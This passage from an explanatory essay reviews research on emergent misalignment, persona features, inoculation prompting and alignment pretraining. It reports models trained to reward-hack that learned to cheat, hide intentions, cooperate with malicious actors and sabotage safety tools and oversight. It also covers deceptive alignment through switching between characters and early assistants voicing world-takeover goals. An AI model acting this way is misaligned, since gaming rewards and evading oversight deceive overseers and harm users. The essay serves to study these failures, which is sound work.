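A different training procedure might find the narrow solution without a penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by training a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varying how the step size changed during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size after it had fallen, which can move a network from one solution to another.

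Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. They found small differences, which shrank as they tested the models on more answers and so were probably mostly noise. In most of their experiments with other models and data, misalignment also grew as the training loss fell. These results support the view that the general solution is hard to avoid, but the test of schedules covered only one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all misaligned.

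They also found that a "generally misaligned" model is misaligned on average, but could be clearly harmful on one question and almost normal on another. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of this variation.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers do not suggest a malicious author, so part of the effect may be that further training on almost anything weakens a model's earlier safety training.

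*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), questions how robust the evidence is. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first round of risky advice caused emergent misalignment, as in earlier studies. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse it, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again.

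But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. So the model had probably learned something about length that looked like a change of values. This criticism applies mainly to the recovery, since the initial misalignment did appear. Rao and colleagues used one model and mostly one dataset, but their result is a good reason to check for surface differences such as length before concluding that training has changed a model's character.

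The same check would be useful for an encouraging result in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Training on insecure code had misaligned a model, and further training on just 120 examples of secure code brought it back to 0% misalignment. This suggests that narrow good behaviour can generalise too. But the model had been well behaved before it learned to write insecure code, so the secure code may have restored an existing character without being enough to create one.

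### Villains in the pretraining text

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which people can interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened each to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

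The most important feature was the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, although some were incoherent. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, almost eliminating it in the model trained on insecure code but having less effect in one trained on bad legal advice.

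In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of a model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reuse something from pretraining, as the reuse argument for niceness requires. It also suggests that the model is simulating a character rather than adopting a surface style, because the features respond to who is speaking and what that person is like. But the reused character was a villain, so to support the argument for niceness, researchers would need to show that a feature for kindness controls a well-behaved assistant in the same way.

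OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment also weakened some features, and that strengthening several of them again made the models behave better. Yet weakening many of the same features in the original model did little to make it malicious. A good assistant may therefore depend on several features that can compensate for each other. The "helpful assistant" in the title is also not necessarily kind, since a helpful employee may care mainly about doing the job well.

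### Fine-tuning as choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose a more general explanation called the persona selection model. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and chatbots. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

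In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like a Bayesian calculation. Suppose the network assigns probabilities to three possible characters for the assistant, and in a training example the assistant writes insecure code without being asked. The probabilities could then change as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
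|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 99% | 0.1% | 51% | 0.4% |
| Careless | 0.9% | 5% | 23% | 8% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 26% | 91% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might write it 90% of the time. The example then provides no evidence about which one is speaking, so each character's probability stays the same. This would explain why the control model did not become malicious. Developers now use the same idea in inoculation prompting, which means changing training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

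The explanation also covers results unrelated to harm. Models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. A person from that time would have given the same answer, but no rule about birds implies it.

There is also some evidence that a good character is already available before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe research by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and places it close to helpful, professional humans. The same direction exists in the base models, so further training did not create it.

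Marks and colleagues suggest that deep learning has an inductive bias towards reusing characters, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. A simulated character already has general abilities, such as pursuing a goal and responding to other people, so training only has to adjust what the character wants.

If they are right, training is unlikely to produce some of the stranger minds in the counting argument, because most possible goals probably belong to no one in the pretraining text. But as with the reuse argument, the available characters include flatterers and schemers as well as kind people. The AI characters include HAL 9000, and Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in this training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, as AIs do in well-known stories.

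The bias may also have limits. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so agency does not have to come from a character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give models more opportunity to develop agency in other ways. Developers used much more of this training in 2025. Marks and colleagues have the impression that the persona selection model did not become less accurate that year, but they have not measured this. They also warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

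### When a model learns to cheat

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote or selected bad examples on purpose. In a November 2025 paper on reward hacking, Anthropic looked for the same effect in a more realistic setting. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it on programming tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, these were real tasks from the development of Claude. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do.

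OpenAI's results were milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited flaws in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Cheating therefore spread to related forms of dishonesty in both companies' experiments. It spread further in Anthropic's, perhaps partly because of the hints Anthropic supplied.

The effect depended on how the prompt described the cheating. Strictly prohibiting it made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder's headline, while inoculation prompts that presented it as permitted reduced the wider misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for cheating after the prompt has forbidden it, the model learns to break rules. If the prompt allows cheating, the model can cheat and still be following instructions.

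This is hard to explain as a surface style or a narrow habit, because the model could write the same test answers into its program whether cheating was permitted or prohibited. The network must represent what the act means in context. Both a simulated character and an approval predictor would do this. An approval predictor would learn that the overseer wants the cheating when it is permitted, and that fooling the overseer is rewarded when cheating is prohibited.

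In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks inoculation works for more capable models and for people, though probably not completely for sufficiently advanced systems. He would still prefer to reward the right behaviour in the first place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so an inoculated model may still be misaligned in ways that a test without the trigger would not detect.

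Inoculation could protect the paperwork assistant's character without helping the user. Suppose the overseers reward summaries that omit missed refunds, and developers add the instruction "mention only this month's items". The assistant is then following instructions when it leaves out the refund, so it doesn't learn to deceive people, but the elderly man still doesn't find out about his £400.

### Adding well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text

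If fine-tuning selects from characters that pretraining provides, developers could provide better ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different versions of the same text. One version had most discussion of AI removed. Two others included millions of extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly in one version and well in the other. These documents were written as news stories, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of text.

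The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it questions that each offered a choice between two actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The extra documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in another 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
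|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. In many of the good examples, an AI considers the bad action and rejects it, which a model trained on filtered text would rarely have seen. The improvement persisted after all the models went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and comparisons. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only near the end of pretraining. The drawback was that average scores on tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

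After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which does not fit a simple account in which models copy the AIs they have read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has seen it clearly. They trained only one model on each version of the text, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though a fall from 45% to 9% probably is not.

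The experiment shows that pretraining text can change which actions a model predicts for an AI assistant, as the persona selection model would lead us to expect. But it is weak evidence of niceness. Most of the questions concerned dangers such as deception and power-seeking, and few would have required the model to notice what a particular person needed. A warm tone could not have raised the scores, since the model only chose between two options. However, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the options, so the good ones may have sounded alike, and a preference for responsible-sounding answers could account for part of the improvement. The researchers did not test whether the models would act the same way in long tasks, or whether the effect would survive the kind of reinforcement learning developers use for their most capable models.

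The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. The invented numbers from the table of characters illustrate why. Each example of unrequested insecure code favours the malicious character over the honest one by 500 to 1. If better pretraining made the malicious character 100 times less likely at the start, a single extra example would more than cancel that improvement, and training on 6,000 examples would overwhelm it.

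### Is the character in control?

Even if an assistant simulates a kind character, something else in the network could influence its behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only while this is useful, which would be deceptive alignment.

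They also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. It could answer most questions as Alice and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, since Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice never answers questions about them, but the model as a whole is deceptive.

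The paperwork assistant could fail in the same way. It might normally simulate a kind bookkeeper who has read all the records, but write its summaries as an equally kind bookkeeper who has read only the current month's. A missed refund from an earlier month would then never appear in a summary, even though neither bookkeeper would hide it.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't meant to write. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Marks and colleagues think the network itself may have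 acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, but they don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

Researchers could use the missed refund to separate the mechanisms, by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the task | Surface style | Simulated character | Niceness predictor | Approval predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant fills in a form with no room for friendly wording | May omit the refund | Reports it if the character is kind | Reports it | Omits it |
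| Earlier text presents the assistant as a ruthless corporate AI | May sound colder | May omit it | Reports it | Omits it |
| The overseer will now check every record | No reliable change | Little change | Reports it, as before | Starts to report it |

The second test best distinguishes a niceness predictor from a more changeable character, because the text changes what the Assistant seems to be like without changing what would be kind to the user. Research by Lu and colleagues suggests that current models are somewhat changeable. Certain conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the models' internal activity away from the Assistant persona and made them behave less like it.
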